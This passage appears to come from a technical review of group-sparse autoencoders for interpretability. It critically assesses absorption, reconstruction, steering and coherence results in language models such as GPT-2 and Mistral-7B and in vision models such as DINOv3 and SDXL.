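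The two versions differ in what they count as a unit. The family test compares a whole SASA group with a single SAE latent, and the group's six coordinates give it more ways to stay active across different members of a family. The first-letter test uses single coordinates in both models, and there most of SASA's advantage in mean absorption disappears. The family result is still relevant because SASA users would normally look at whole groups. It shows that groups are better detectors of families, but not that grouping prevents absorption between individual directions.

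Even with whole groups, the information about a family is spread across more than one group. With 240 active latents, full absorption for families was only 0.8%, so the main group was almost always active on members of its family. But mean absorption was 45.7%, which means that other groups supplied much of the information.

In the June 2026 version of the paper, Dalili and Mahdavi made a stronger claim about first letters. They reported mean absorption on GPT-2 of 6.6% for SASA and 37.2% for the published ReLU SAE. When all the models were trained on the same data, SASA scored 4.6% and Top-k 11.4%. In the latest version, Top-k with 60 active latents scores 11.6%, nearly the same as before, but SASA now scores 10.7% and BatchTopK scores lower than both. Dalili and Mahdavi now say that the first-letter result depends on the setting. Some baselines also changed a lot between versions. The published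 Mistral-7B SAE went from 24.0% to 66.1%, so scores from different versions should not be compared.

### Telling the members of a family apart

A group that detects weekdays is more useful if its coordinates also show which weekday is present. To test whether coordinates carry this kind of information, Dalili and Mahdavi trained a classifier to identify the specific member of a category, such as the weekday, from the coordinates of one SASA group or from up to six SAE latents. With 120 active latents per token, the classifier was right 86.2% of the time with SASA and 68.9% with BatchTopK, the best of the ordinary SAEs. Accuracy rose to 94.8% for SASA with four groups and 86.7% for BatchTopK with up to 24 latents.

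The selection rule favors groups here because a unit qualifies only if it fires on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that fires only on "Monday" covers about a seventh of the weekday examples, so the rule excludes it even though it identifies that day perfectly. This seems to have left some SAEs with few latents to use. In a smaller Top-k SAE with 30 active latents per token, accuracy was 51.6% whether the classifier could use six latents or 24, which suggests that no more than six qualified.

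The result supports the claim that when one unit detects the whole family, a SASA group usually retains the distinctions between members, and a researcher can read them from six numbers without first assembling a set of latents. The test doesn't compare how much information about weekdays the two codes contain, since an ordinary SAE with a separate latent for each day could score badly on it and still identify every day.

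### The loss in reconstruction

SASA pays for this with less accurate reconstruction. With 12,288 decoder directions on GPT-2, the CE scores were:

| Active latents per token | Top-k SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| 60 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| 120 | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 240 | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The gap is small in percentage points, but all these scores are close to the maximum. With 60 active latents, SASA loses 2.7% and the Top-k SAE loses 0.8%. Even with 120 active latents, SASA scores slightly below the Top-k SAE with 30.

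One likely reason is that many features of text need only one direction. SASA has to activate all six latents of a group to represent such a feature, so with 60 active latents it can use only ten groups, whereas a Top-k SAE can use its 60 latents for 60 different features. The team that trained paired latents had also raised the concern that most features might not belong in a group.

### What the groups contain

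To see how each model divides the months, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the units that fire on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. They found 77 such latents in the SAE and 8 such groups in SASA. The dominant units accounted for 28% of the selected units' total activity on month names in the SAE and 67% in SASA.

SASA therefore spreads the months over fewer units, so a researcher would have much less to assemble. But part of the difference comes from the size of the units. SASA's groups have six latents on GPT-2 and eight on Mistral-7B, so eight groups contain 48 or 64 decoder directions, not far from 77. The two percentages also have different baselines. If all the selected units were equally active, each SAE latent would carry 1.3% of the activity and each SASA group 12.5%. The months also still use eight groups instead of one. Dalili and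 Mahdavi proved that one group gives the lowest loss for a single isolated feature, but the months in real text evidently don't meet the conditions of that proof.

Other groups cover more than one family. Group 1473 in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues had found 35 SAE latents for days, months and years, and the June version presented the group's six directions as a consolidation of all 35. But six directions can't capture everything those latents describe. In raw GPT-2 activations, it takes 14 dimensions to account for 90% of the variance in temporal words. A group this broad might represent a general concept of time, or it might combine several features that training happened to place together. The five highest-activity contexts that Dalili and Mahdavi list are all weekdays in news reports, so a researcher who read only those would probably have labelled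 the group "weekdays".

In the June version, Dalili and Mahdavi also said that the group recovers the cyclic order of the seasons. In the latest version, they explain that they fitted the circle in the plot to the calendar. They averaged the group's coordinates for each month and chose the linear projection that brought the twelve averages closest to evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. Each season is the average of its months, so its position follows from theirs. With six coordinates and twelve points, such a fit would explain about 55% of the variance on average even if the data were random. The plot shows that the group's coordinates are compatible with a calendar-like arrangement, which is weaker evidence than finding a ring without looking for one.

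In Mistral-7B, group 1570 responds to cities, countries and continents. Dalili and Mahdavi plotted its coordinates for 3,552 cities and their countries, and the cities and countries fell into distinct regions. Every prompt had the form "City: … Country: … Continent: …", so each name followed a label giving its type. The separation may reflect those labels as well as the places.

SASA's groups do about as well as ordinary latents in tests of automated description, where a language model describes a unit and then uses the description to predict where the unit will fire. In the June version, the accuracy was 0.833 for SASA, 0.840 for BatchTopK and 0.831 for Top-k. A group has six dimensions to describe, so matching a single latent is a respectable result, but it hardly supports the June abstract's claim of improved interpretability.

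Dalili and Mahdavi also checked whether groups duplicate one another. Among the 500 most active groups of a GPT-2 model, the median overlap between two subspaces was 0.131, about as expected for random subspaces of a few dimensions. Only 0.16% of pairs, or roughly 200, overlapped by more than 0.5, so near-copies are rare. Many features could still be split between groups, because in Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial data, two groups that split a feature ended up almost perpendicular.

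### Adding and removing a group

Dalili and Mahdavi changed Mistral-7B's predictions by moving a raw activation around the ring of weekdays, without using SASA's groups. Their result is therefore evidence about Mistral-7B, much like the ring experiments of Engels and colleagues, and doesn't show that SASA has learned the ring.

The latest version adds interventions on the learned groups. For months and for weekdays, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the group whose norm best detected the names in ordinary text. They used prompts that repeat a sentence and stop before the name, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the activation at the first "Monday" and measured the total probability that the next word was a day name.

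In the addition test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the group's average contribution for month or weekday names to the activation at that noun. In the removal test, they kept the name and deleted everything in the activation that lay within the group's eight-dimensional subspace. As controls, they used the next-best group for the same concept, the group for the other concept, and random directions or subspaces. The table gives the total probability of month or weekday names, with the added vector at twice its natural size:

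| | Months, after adding | Weekdays, after adding | Months, after removing | Weekdays, after removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.6% | 5.0% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Selected group | 78.7% | 80.1% | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Next-best group for the concept | 7.2% | 11.3% | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Group for the other concept | 7.2% | 8.7% | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random | 5.9% | 5.9% | 86.1% | 90.0% |

The effect is large and specific to the chosen group. The added vector has a weaker effect at its natural size, raising the probabilities to 34.6% for months and 52.0% for weekdays. Adding the month vector to weekday prompts raised the probability of a month name from 0.6% to 56.8%, even though a month doesn't fit in sentences like "The class meets on March." Subtracting a random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the size of the change can't explain the removal result.

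These tests show that the groups affect whether the model predicts a month or a weekday, but they don't show whether the groups affect which month or weekday it predicts. The measure adds up all the names in the family, so replacing Monday with Thursday would leave it unchanged. The added vector is an average over the names, so if the group contained only an evenly spaced ring, the positions would cancel out and the vector would be close to zero. Its strong effect implies that the group has a component common to all the names, which a single latent in an ordinary SAE could also represent. Dalili and Mahdavi didn't include such a latent as a control in these tests.

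Removing the group eliminated only about half of the name's effect, since the probability is about 5% when an unrelated noun replaces the name. The other half may come from other groups, or information from the name may have reached later words before layer 8.

To test the group as a ring, one could move its coordinates from Monday's position to Thursday's and check whether the model then predicts Thursday. In the June version, Dalili and Mahdavi left finding meaningful coordinates inside a group, and using them for steering, to future work. They acknowledged that learning a subspace doesn't by itself show how a feature's values are arranged within it.

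### Whether groups suit language

Fel and colleagues suspect that group sparsity is the wrong assumption for language. They expect that applying it directly to text or video would fit the data poorly, just as an ordinary SAE fits curved features poorly. They argue that when the structure is hierarchical, changes over time, overlaps or is built up from parts, the model's units should change to match. Their evidence comes from vision and image generation, and they didn't test this on a language model.

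SASA's results partly support the suspicion. First-letter absorption comes from a hierarchy of features, and SASA didn't consistently lower its mean score. SASA's design doesn't require a general group to stay active when a more specific one fires.

The reconstruction results also suggest that groups describe text less compactly than they describe images. In vision, Fel and colleagues found that moderately sized groups reduced the number of bits needed to describe an activation. The same count can be made roughly for GPT-2 by comparing the Top-k SAE with 30 active latents to SASA with 120, which preserve the model's predictions about equally well. Specifying which 30 of 12,288 latents are active takes about 300 bits, and specifying which 20 of 2,048 groups are active takes about 159. SASA saves about 141 bits there but has 90 more coefficients to transmit, so its code is shorter only if each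 of those takes fewer than about 1.6 bits, which is possible if most of them are weak. This estimate is calculated from the published scores and omits the residual, which a proper comparison would have to count, as Fel and colleagues did for DINOv3. It also uses groups of six, whereas the best sizes in vision were between two and four.

Other results count against the suspicion, at least in its general form. If multi-dimensional units were not useful for describing language, SASA's groups would be unlikely to detect whole families and keep their members distinguishable, or to influence the model's predictions so specifically. But weekdays and months are among the clearest known examples of multi-dimensional features in text, so success on them is weak evidence of how common such features are. A model with many single latents and a few groups might describe text better than either design,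 though Jerpelea and Ananthram couldn't get mixed sizes to match the features even in artificial data.

Dalili and Mahdavi divided GPT-2's raw activations into 256 clusters and described each cluster by its own 16 directions. This captured 84.0% of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5% for 256 directions shared by all clusters. Activations within a cluster therefore vary mainly in a few directions. But a cluster may contain several features that occur together, so the result doesn't show that any single feature has several dimensions. It fits a mixture of regions, as in MFA, at least as directly as it fits a sum of groups.

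MFA and SMixAE both came out of research on language models, and Francel presents SMixAE as a step towards finding curved features in these models without labels. Fel and colleagues scored both methods on artificial sums of shapes, where the correct number of active features was known. MFA assumes one component per activation, which should also be a handicap on text if text activations are sums of many features. The handicap would be smaller if they are closer to a set of separate regions, and the ranking from the artificial data might then not hold.

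The part of the warning about time is still open, because SASA encodes every token separately. A topic can last for a paragraph while the grammatical role changes with each word, and SASA's loss treats both the same way. Testing whether this matters would require comparing SASA with a group-sparse model that also uses the preceding tokens.

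## Evidence from vision and image-generation models

Fel and colleagues doubt that groups suit language but expect them to suit vision, where a curve or a face can vary smoothly in several ways at once. They looked for recognisable groups in three models: InceptionV1, an older image classifier; DINOv3, on which they had already measured description length and stable rank; and SDXL, which generates images from text.

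### Curves in InceptionV1

In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues showed that each of InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. In 2024, Gorton used an SAE to find latents for orientations that no neuron covered. Each neuron or latent responds to one slice of the circle of orientations, just as each SAE latent for a ring in a language model responds to one slice of the ring.

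Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 latents per group and found one group that stays active at every orientation. They then generated images of curves at angles θ from 0° to 360° and recorded m(θ), the vector that the group adds to the reconstruction. A full turn brings the curve back to where it started, so m(θ) traces a closed loop, and they could break it down into waves:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

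Each pair of vectors a_ω and b_ω describes one harmonic. The first harmonic (ω = 1) repeats once per turn, so it distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats twice per turn, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180°. The third repeats every 120°. These three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the group's variance.

Earlier research found families of curve neurons whose responses repeat every 180°, and Fel and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to the second harmonic. This is plausible because the second harmonic also repeats every 180°. A direct test would change the second harmonic and measure whether the neurons' responses change.

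Harmonics can describe any response on a circle, including noise, so finding some variance in the second and third proves little by itself. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the group with a null baseline. They kept the first harmonic of the group's input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same group. They repeated this 200 times. The table gives the share of variance in each harmonic:

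| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to the curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The group | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second and third harmonics are hundreds of times stronger in the group than in the noise baseline. The raw response contains even more of them, so they come from the network, not the autoencoder.

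The baseline is easy to beat, though, because its noise is unrelated from one angle to the next. In a real network, similar curves give similar activations, and any smooth response has most of its variance in the first few harmonics. Narrow curve detectors would produce the same pattern. By a rough calculation (not a published result), identical detectors spaced evenly around the circle, each with a bell-shaped response with a standard deviation of 20°, would have 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of their variance in the first four harmonics. These figures are close to those for the raw response in the table. The harmonics may therefore be another way of describing the known detectors rather than separate symmetries the network has learned.

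Fel and colleagues also say that the division into many SAE latents is an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. The group supports this insofar as it shows that one unit can cover all the orientations. But the network's own curve neurons also divide the circle. Later layers take input from those neurons, so the slices may matter to the computation even if a single subspace describes them more compactly.

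### Objects and smooth maps in DINOv3

The curve study had a known answer to compare with. For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues first used labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they searched for the single group that detects it best:

1. For every group, they fitted a direction inside its subspace that separates patches in images of the class from patches in other images.
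2. They scored each image by its highest value along that direction, over all 196 patches.
3. They set the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the class's images that the group detects.
4. They kept the group with the highest F1.

The baseline was an SAE of the same design with one latent per group. The groups scored higher than the SAE at every number of active units, and the gap widened as the groups grew. Fel and colleagues plot these scores as curves but don't state their values.

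The procedure favors groups because it uses the class labels to choose a direction within each group, while an SAE latent has only one direction and so leaves nothing to fit. A fairer baseline would fit a direction within the span of several SAE latents, or within a random subspace of the same size. The test also doesn't check whether a whole group corresponds to one class. A group that responds to all dogs could do well on dozens of breeds if each breed lies in a different direction inside it, which would be a good result for a multi-dimensional feature.

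Linear classifiers trained on the whole code, instead of a single group, recognised ImageNet classes better than classifiers trained on raw DINOv3 activations. They did almost as well as those trained on raw activations at dividing images into regions and estimating depth.

Fel and colleagues also measured how smoothly each group's activity varies across an image. They mapped the group's norm over the 14 × 14 patches, scaled the map to length 1, and summed the absolute differences between neighbouring patches to get its total variation, which is lower for smoother maps. For example, 16 equally active patches away from the image's edges have a total variation of 4 if they form a square and 16 if no two of them touch. With 64 units active per patch, maps averaged over the eight strongest units in each image were about five times smoother for groups of four than for single latents.

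This is what one would expect if each SAE latent covers part of an object and each group covers the whole object. But a smooth map isn't necessarily meaningful. A group that fired equally on every patch would have a total variation of zero, the lowest possible value, whatever it responded to.

### Reading groups by eye

To see what varies inside a group, Fel and colleagues find the main directions in which its contributions vary and colour each image patch by its coordinates along the first three. They describe one DINOv3 group that responds to arches in viaducts and churches, with colours that change gradually from the base of an arch to its top. Another group responds to hands holding an object, and its colours change from the wrist to the fingertips. They also generate images to match chosen points in a group's subspace. In one group, the images change from cabbage leaves to cauliflower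 florets as the point moves.

These examples are easy to understand, but the colours have no baseline. Neighbouring patches of an object tend to have similar activations, so a random three-dimensional projection would probably also produce gradual changes of colour. Comparing the learned groups with random subspaces would show how much of the pattern is due to training.

### Light and shadow

Rendered scenes allow a stricter test, because the researcher controls what changes. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around each one at several heights. They then ranked DINOv3's groups by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all twelve.

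One group followed the amount of sunlight on the object, and another followed the amount of shadow it cast. Both were active on every model, so they don't depend on one particular shape. At every height tested, the norm of the first group rose and fell with the true brightness as the sun moved around. Its coordinates also ordered the patches by how brightly they were lit.

This is the paper's best evidence that a group can match a physical property, since the renderer supplies the correct answer. But Fel and colleagues chose the two groups from a large dictionary using the same twelve models on which they display the results. Choosing the groups on eight models and testing them on the other four would have ruled out a lucky fit. Fel and colleagues also say that an SAE would split lighting into many latents, one for each region and intensity, but they don't measure this. If brightness shows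 up in the group norm, a single latent might track it just as well.

The result also complicates the usual reading of a group, in which the norm shows whether a feature is present and the coordinates show its value. Here the norm itself gives the amount of light, which is natural for a quantity that can be larger or smaller. A weakly active group may therefore indicate either low light or an uncertain detection.

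### Moving within a group in SDXL

These results compare groups with the content of images, but they don't show that a model's output depends on the groups. To test this, Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 latents per group on one layer of SDXL. They then prompted SDXL for a picture of a pretzel and held the pretzel group at a fixed value over four denoising steps. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

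Fel and colleagues chose values that the group had taken on real inputs. To move between these values in an orderly way, they fitted a Kohonen map, a two-dimensional grid that bends to follow a cloud of points, and generated one image for each point on the grid. In the grid of hats, they report gradual changes in the angle of the brim, the shape of the crown and the direction the hat faces. In the grid of coffee cups, the milk pattern, spoon position and cup design change. Neighbouring images look alike, but neither axis corresponds to a single property such as brim angle.

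Fel and colleagues argue that following the cloud of real values keeps the images natural, whereas an arbitrary direction could spoil them. They say one could compute how natural the results are, but they regard the point as evident and report no score. Several other measurements are missing:

- They don't compare the pretzel group with a random subspace of the same size. Changing any part of an intermediate activation could alter the details of the image.
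- They don't steer with SAE latents for the same object, so the claim that groups do better has no direct test.
- They don't measure how much the rest of the image changes, or whether one setting has the same effect with another prompt or another starting noise.

The prompt also names the object, so the experiment shows that the group affects what kind of pretzel SDXL draws, but not that it affects whether SDXL draws one. By contrast, Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on Mistral-7B showed that a group affects whether the model predicts a weekday. They did not show that it affects which weekday the model predicts.

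### Features spread over several groups

Jerpelea and Ananthram, who had no part in developing BSFs, trained them on DINOv3 and on CLIP, with 64 groups of three latents active at a time. They rendered artificial images that varied in colour, position, orientation, shape and pattern spacing, and found groups dedicated to each of these properties.

Jerpelea and Ananthram then removed groups, or added the groups' contributions, on labelled ImageNet photographs. The groups affected their associated features, but most features were split over several groups, and the researchers had to remove "quite a few blocks at once" to see the effect on the features they had chosen. They describe this in a few lines, without giving the number of groups or the size of the effects.

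This finding limits what one can conclude from Fel and colleagues' examples. A group may respond to arches and have a clear internal layout while other groups also carry information about arches. Such splitting is not surprising in a real network, since it also occurred in the artificial data, where every feature could easily have fitted into one group. It is also consistent with the results for Mistral-7B, where removing the best group for weekdays eliminated only about half of the effect.

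### Comparing two vision models

Jerpelea and Ananthram's main interest was in comparing models, which they did with a group version of the crosscoder. For an image, let x^A be the activation of model A and x^B the activation of model B. The crosscoder adds the scores from two encoders, keeps the k groups with the largest norms, and uses the resulting code to reconstruct both activations:

z = TopK(E^A x^A + E^B x^B)

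x̂^A = Σ_g D_g^A z_g

x̂^B = Σ_g D_g^B z_g

If both decoders use a group, the two models presumably share a feature. The merging problem described earlier makes this inference unreliable, because the two decoders can also use the same group for unrelated features.

Reserving some groups for each model made such mergers much rarer in artificial data. Jerpelea and Ananthram then applied this version to layer 10 of DINOv3 and CLIP. It had 8,192 groups, of which 4,096 were shared and 2,048 were reserved for each model. It explained 71% of the variance in DINOv3 and 66% in CLIP, and only one group never fired.

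To see what the crosscoder had learned, they matched its groups with those of BSFs trained on each model separately, by how closely their activity correlated:

| | DINOv3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the separate BSF's groups with a match | 82% | 53% |
| Matches among the shared groups | 26% | 62% |
| Matches among the groups reserved for DINOv3 | 73% | 5% |
| Matches among the groups reserved for CLIP | 1% | 33% |

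Jerpelea and Ananthram read this as a sign that the crosscoder learned DINOv3's features well, but treated CLIP's as mostly shared and missed many of them. They leave open whether CLIP's visual features are a subset of DINOv3's or are just harder to recover.

Their other comparison seems to conflict with the table. When they paired the groups of the separate BSFs directly, they found a few hundred strong matches and concluded that groups private to one model are rare. Yet nearly three-quarters of the DINOv3 matches in the crosscoder are among groups reserved for DINOv3, possibly because the researchers fixed the number of reserved groups in advance. Training will use those groups if that improves the reconstruction, even for features that CLIP also has. The size of the private part is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much the models differ.

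### Forming groups with object labels

Training alone doesn't reliably collect a concept in one group, but a researcher could use labels to encourage it. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) does this by training a Vanilla BSF for DINOv3 with COCO photographs whose objects annotators have outlined. The outlines affect training in two ways, and the finished model doesn't need them.

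For each of 75 object categories, Chang and Krutsylo collect the patches at least half covered by the object. They find the directions that account for most of the squared length of the patches' activations and use them as the initial decoder directions of one group. Any additional groups start with random directions. The model then trains on reconstruction alone for a while.

After this warm-up, the researchers choose the groups that will represent each category and add two terms to the loss:

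loss = reconstruction error + λ_C · contrast loss + λ_D · detection loss

The contrast loss uses the difference δx between the average activation on an object and the average activation on patches without that object's category. If the chosen group contributes δr to this difference, the loss is ‖δx − δr‖² / ‖δx‖², so the group must reconstruct what distinguishes the object from its surroundings to lower the loss. The detection loss is lower when the group's norm is high on the object and low elsewhere. A separate procedure adjusts the weights of the two losses during training.

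### How coherent the guided groups are

Chang and Krutsylo compared four models with 75 groups each: GGF, an ordinary Vanilla BSF, a supervised Vanilla BSF, and SLiCS. The supervised Vanilla BSF has the same two object losses as GGF but starts from random directions and keeps the weights fixed. SLiCS is an existing supervised method that learns one set of directions per category and allows no negative coefficients.

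AI models did the judging. For every group, the reviewers saw the strongest responses from six images, arranged in three pairs, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the two marked regions in a pair shared a specific meaning, such as a type of object, a part or a material. They also judged whether one theme fitted at least five of the six images. Each score is the majority verdict of three separate runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged over seven training runs:

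| | Pairs, all labels | Whole group, all labels | Pairs, half the labels | Whole group, half the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGF | 93.4% | 99.4% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| SLiCS | 83.4% | 97.1% | – | – |
| Supervised Vanilla BSF | 67.9% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| Vanilla BSF | 59.9% | 66.1% | 60.4% | 64.4% |

Three runs of one model are likely to share the same biases, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reviewers. Chang and Krutsylo also used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave lower scores overall but still ranked GGF first. On pairs, GGF scored 9.5 points higher than SLiCS.

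GGF's lead over supervised Vanilla is striking because both receive the same object losses. They differ only in the starting directions and the adjustable weights. With 75 groups and 75 categories, GGF can start with one group for every category and no random groups, which probably explains much of its lead.

Having only 75 groups also affects the ordinary BSF. DINOv3 represents far more than 75 things, so groups have to cover several of them, and the score of 59.9% may not hold for a BSF with thousands of groups. The GGF codes also aren't very sparse at this size. In the COCO comparison with SLiCS, 32 of the 75 groups were active on every patch.

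The SLiCS baseline was designed for whole images, and Chang and Krutsylo adapted it to patches. Training the adapted version lowered its Capture, the share of the object contrast that one group reconstructs, from 37.2% to 25.4%. GGF reached 40.9%, which is 15.5 points above the trained SLiCS but only 3.7 points above its untrained starting point. Chang and Krutsylo acknowledge that the starting point is the more conservative comparison. Training may also have lowered the coherence score for SLiCS.

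### Categories without guidance

High coherence on labelled categories might only show that the model learned its labels. Chang and Krutsylo therefore repeated the training with the labels of about half the categories and tested it on the others. They used a separate set of 400 images to choose the best group for each category and to set a threshold that about 5% of images without the object would pass. They then applied the group to 1,500 new images and counted how many of those containing the object it detected.

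For categories without guidance, one GGF group detected 66.1% of these images, compared with 59.2% for supervised Vanilla and 57.2% for Vanilla. This advantage is much smaller than the one for guided categories. When training used all the labels, one GGF group detected 90.6%. The unguided objects could also appear in the training photographs, but training did not use their labels.

Detecting that an object is somewhere in an image is easier than locating it, because a group that responds to kitchens will identify many images that contain forks without responding to the forks themselves. On the unguided categories, GGF was hardly better than supervised Vanilla at ranking the object's own patches above other patches, with average precision of 22.9% against 22.2%. Guidance on some categories may therefore help groups respond to the kinds of scene in which other objects occur, more than to the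 objects themselves.

The coherence scores with half the labels average over all 75 groups, including those for guided categories, so they don't show how coherent the groups for unguided categories are.

### What the labels contribute

A larger experiment with 4,096 groups separates the effects of the starting directions and the losses. Average precision again measures how well a group's norm ranks the object's patches above others:

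| | Capture | Average precision | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| Starting directions from labels | 23.6% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| Starting directions and object losses, fixed weights | 42.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| GGF | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The starting directions mainly help groups respond in the right place. The object losses account for most of the gain in Capture, as expected, because the contrast loss trains a group to reconstruct the difference that Capture measures. Reconstruction of the whole activation gets slightly worse. Adjusting the weights during training adds very little.

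Even with guidance, the chosen group reconstructs less than half of the contrast between an object and its surroundings. The remainder lies in other groups or in the reconstruction error. This supports Jerpelea and Ananthram's observation that features in vision models spread over several groups, and quantifies it for objects. But the result may overstate the spread, because the contrast can include other objects and background that differ between the two sets of patches, and no single group should be expected to reconstruct all of those differences.

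### Grouping patches instead of latents

An SAE can also produce smooth maps without multi-dimensional units. Liao and colleagues' structured SAE has ordinary single latents but encourages each one to cover a coherent region of an image. They divide each image into regions based on how strongly the patches attend to one another inside the model and how close together they are. For each latent and region, they compute the Euclidean norm of the latent's activity over the region's patches.

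They then add two penalties. The first sums these norms within each region and averages the sums over regions. The second sums each latent's norms over all regions, squares the total, and averages over latents. If a latent has value 1 on four patches in the same region, its norm there is 2 and the squared total is 4. If the four patches are in four different regions, it has four norms of 1, and the squared total is 16. Both penalties therefore favour latents that stay within one region.

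On Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the penalties improved the overlap between latents and regions and reduced the number of active latents by about 61 on average, while the SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance. But Liao and colleagues measured the overlap against the same kind of regions used in the penalties, so the improvement is evidence that the penalties work as intended, not that the regions match objects as a person would outline them.

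The text that the same SAE encodes provides better evidence, since the penalties apply only to image patches. The researchers also scored how consistently each latent responds to one meaning, and this score rose by an average of 2.4% across images and text. The improvement is small, but the regions can't have directly produced the part of it that comes from text.

Given these results, the smooth maps of Fel and colleagues are not evidence that a feature has several dimensions, because a latent can cover a coherent region and still have only one direction.

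### What would count as a match

A subspace matches a concept well if its group is active exactly when the concept is present, its coordinates follow the concept's variation, and other groups contain little of the concept. None of the usual kinds of evidence covers all three conditions.

Selected examples can suggest what a group represents, but the strongest ones can hide the rest of its activity. The top contexts for the GPT-2 group were all weekdays, although it also responded to months, years and seasons. Showing inputs from the whole range of the group norm would give a fairer picture. The colours inside a group also need checking. DINOv3's activations contain patterns tied to the position of a patch. Chang and Krutsylo subtract these patterns before training, but Fel and colleagues describe only rescaling the activations, so part of the change from the base of an arch to its top could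 reflect height in the image.

Automated judges can examine every group, which avoids relying on hand-picked examples. However, a coherence test can reward the splitting that groups are supposed to prevent. An SAE latent that fires only on curves at one orientation would produce six very similar images and score perfectly, while a group that covers all orientations would produce more varied images. Coherence is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much of the concept the group covers, so Chang and Krutsylo's detection results matter as much as their coherence scores.

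This measure relies on COCO's labels, but DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images, so its features need not match COCO's categories. A group for feathers would be poor at detecting distant birds in flight, and the lighting group would fail every test based on object names. A low score can mean that the group mixes unrelated concepts or that the label is the wrong one for it. A high score is easier to interpret, provided that the labels weren't also used to choose a direction inside the group.

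Controlled stimuli let a researcher vary one property and keep the others fixed, which photographs rarely allow. Bright sunlight and dark shadows usually occur together in photographs, for instance, but a renderer can remove the shadows and keep the light. Researchers can therefore test a group's coordinates as well as its norm. They could learn how the coordinates relate to the sun's direction on some objects, then predict the direction on others. However, only some concepts can be rendered, and a network may treat artificial images differently from photographs.

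Showing that the network uses a group requires an intervention. Chang and Krutsylo removed the contributions of selected groups and found that classifiers trained on the activations became less accurate. This shows that the groups carry information about objects, but a classifier added by the researcher can be trained on information that DINOv3 never uses. Removing a group and measuring the network's own output avoids this problem, though a small effect is ambiguous when other groups carry the same information.

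Changing a group's coordinates is more informative than removing the group, because it tests whether positions within the group have the meaning that the plots suggest. In SDXL, this would mean predicting the brim angle from the coordinates before generating the hat, then measuring the angle in the image. Repeating the test with a random subspace and with a set of SAE latents would show whether the learned group predicts and controls the angle better than either.
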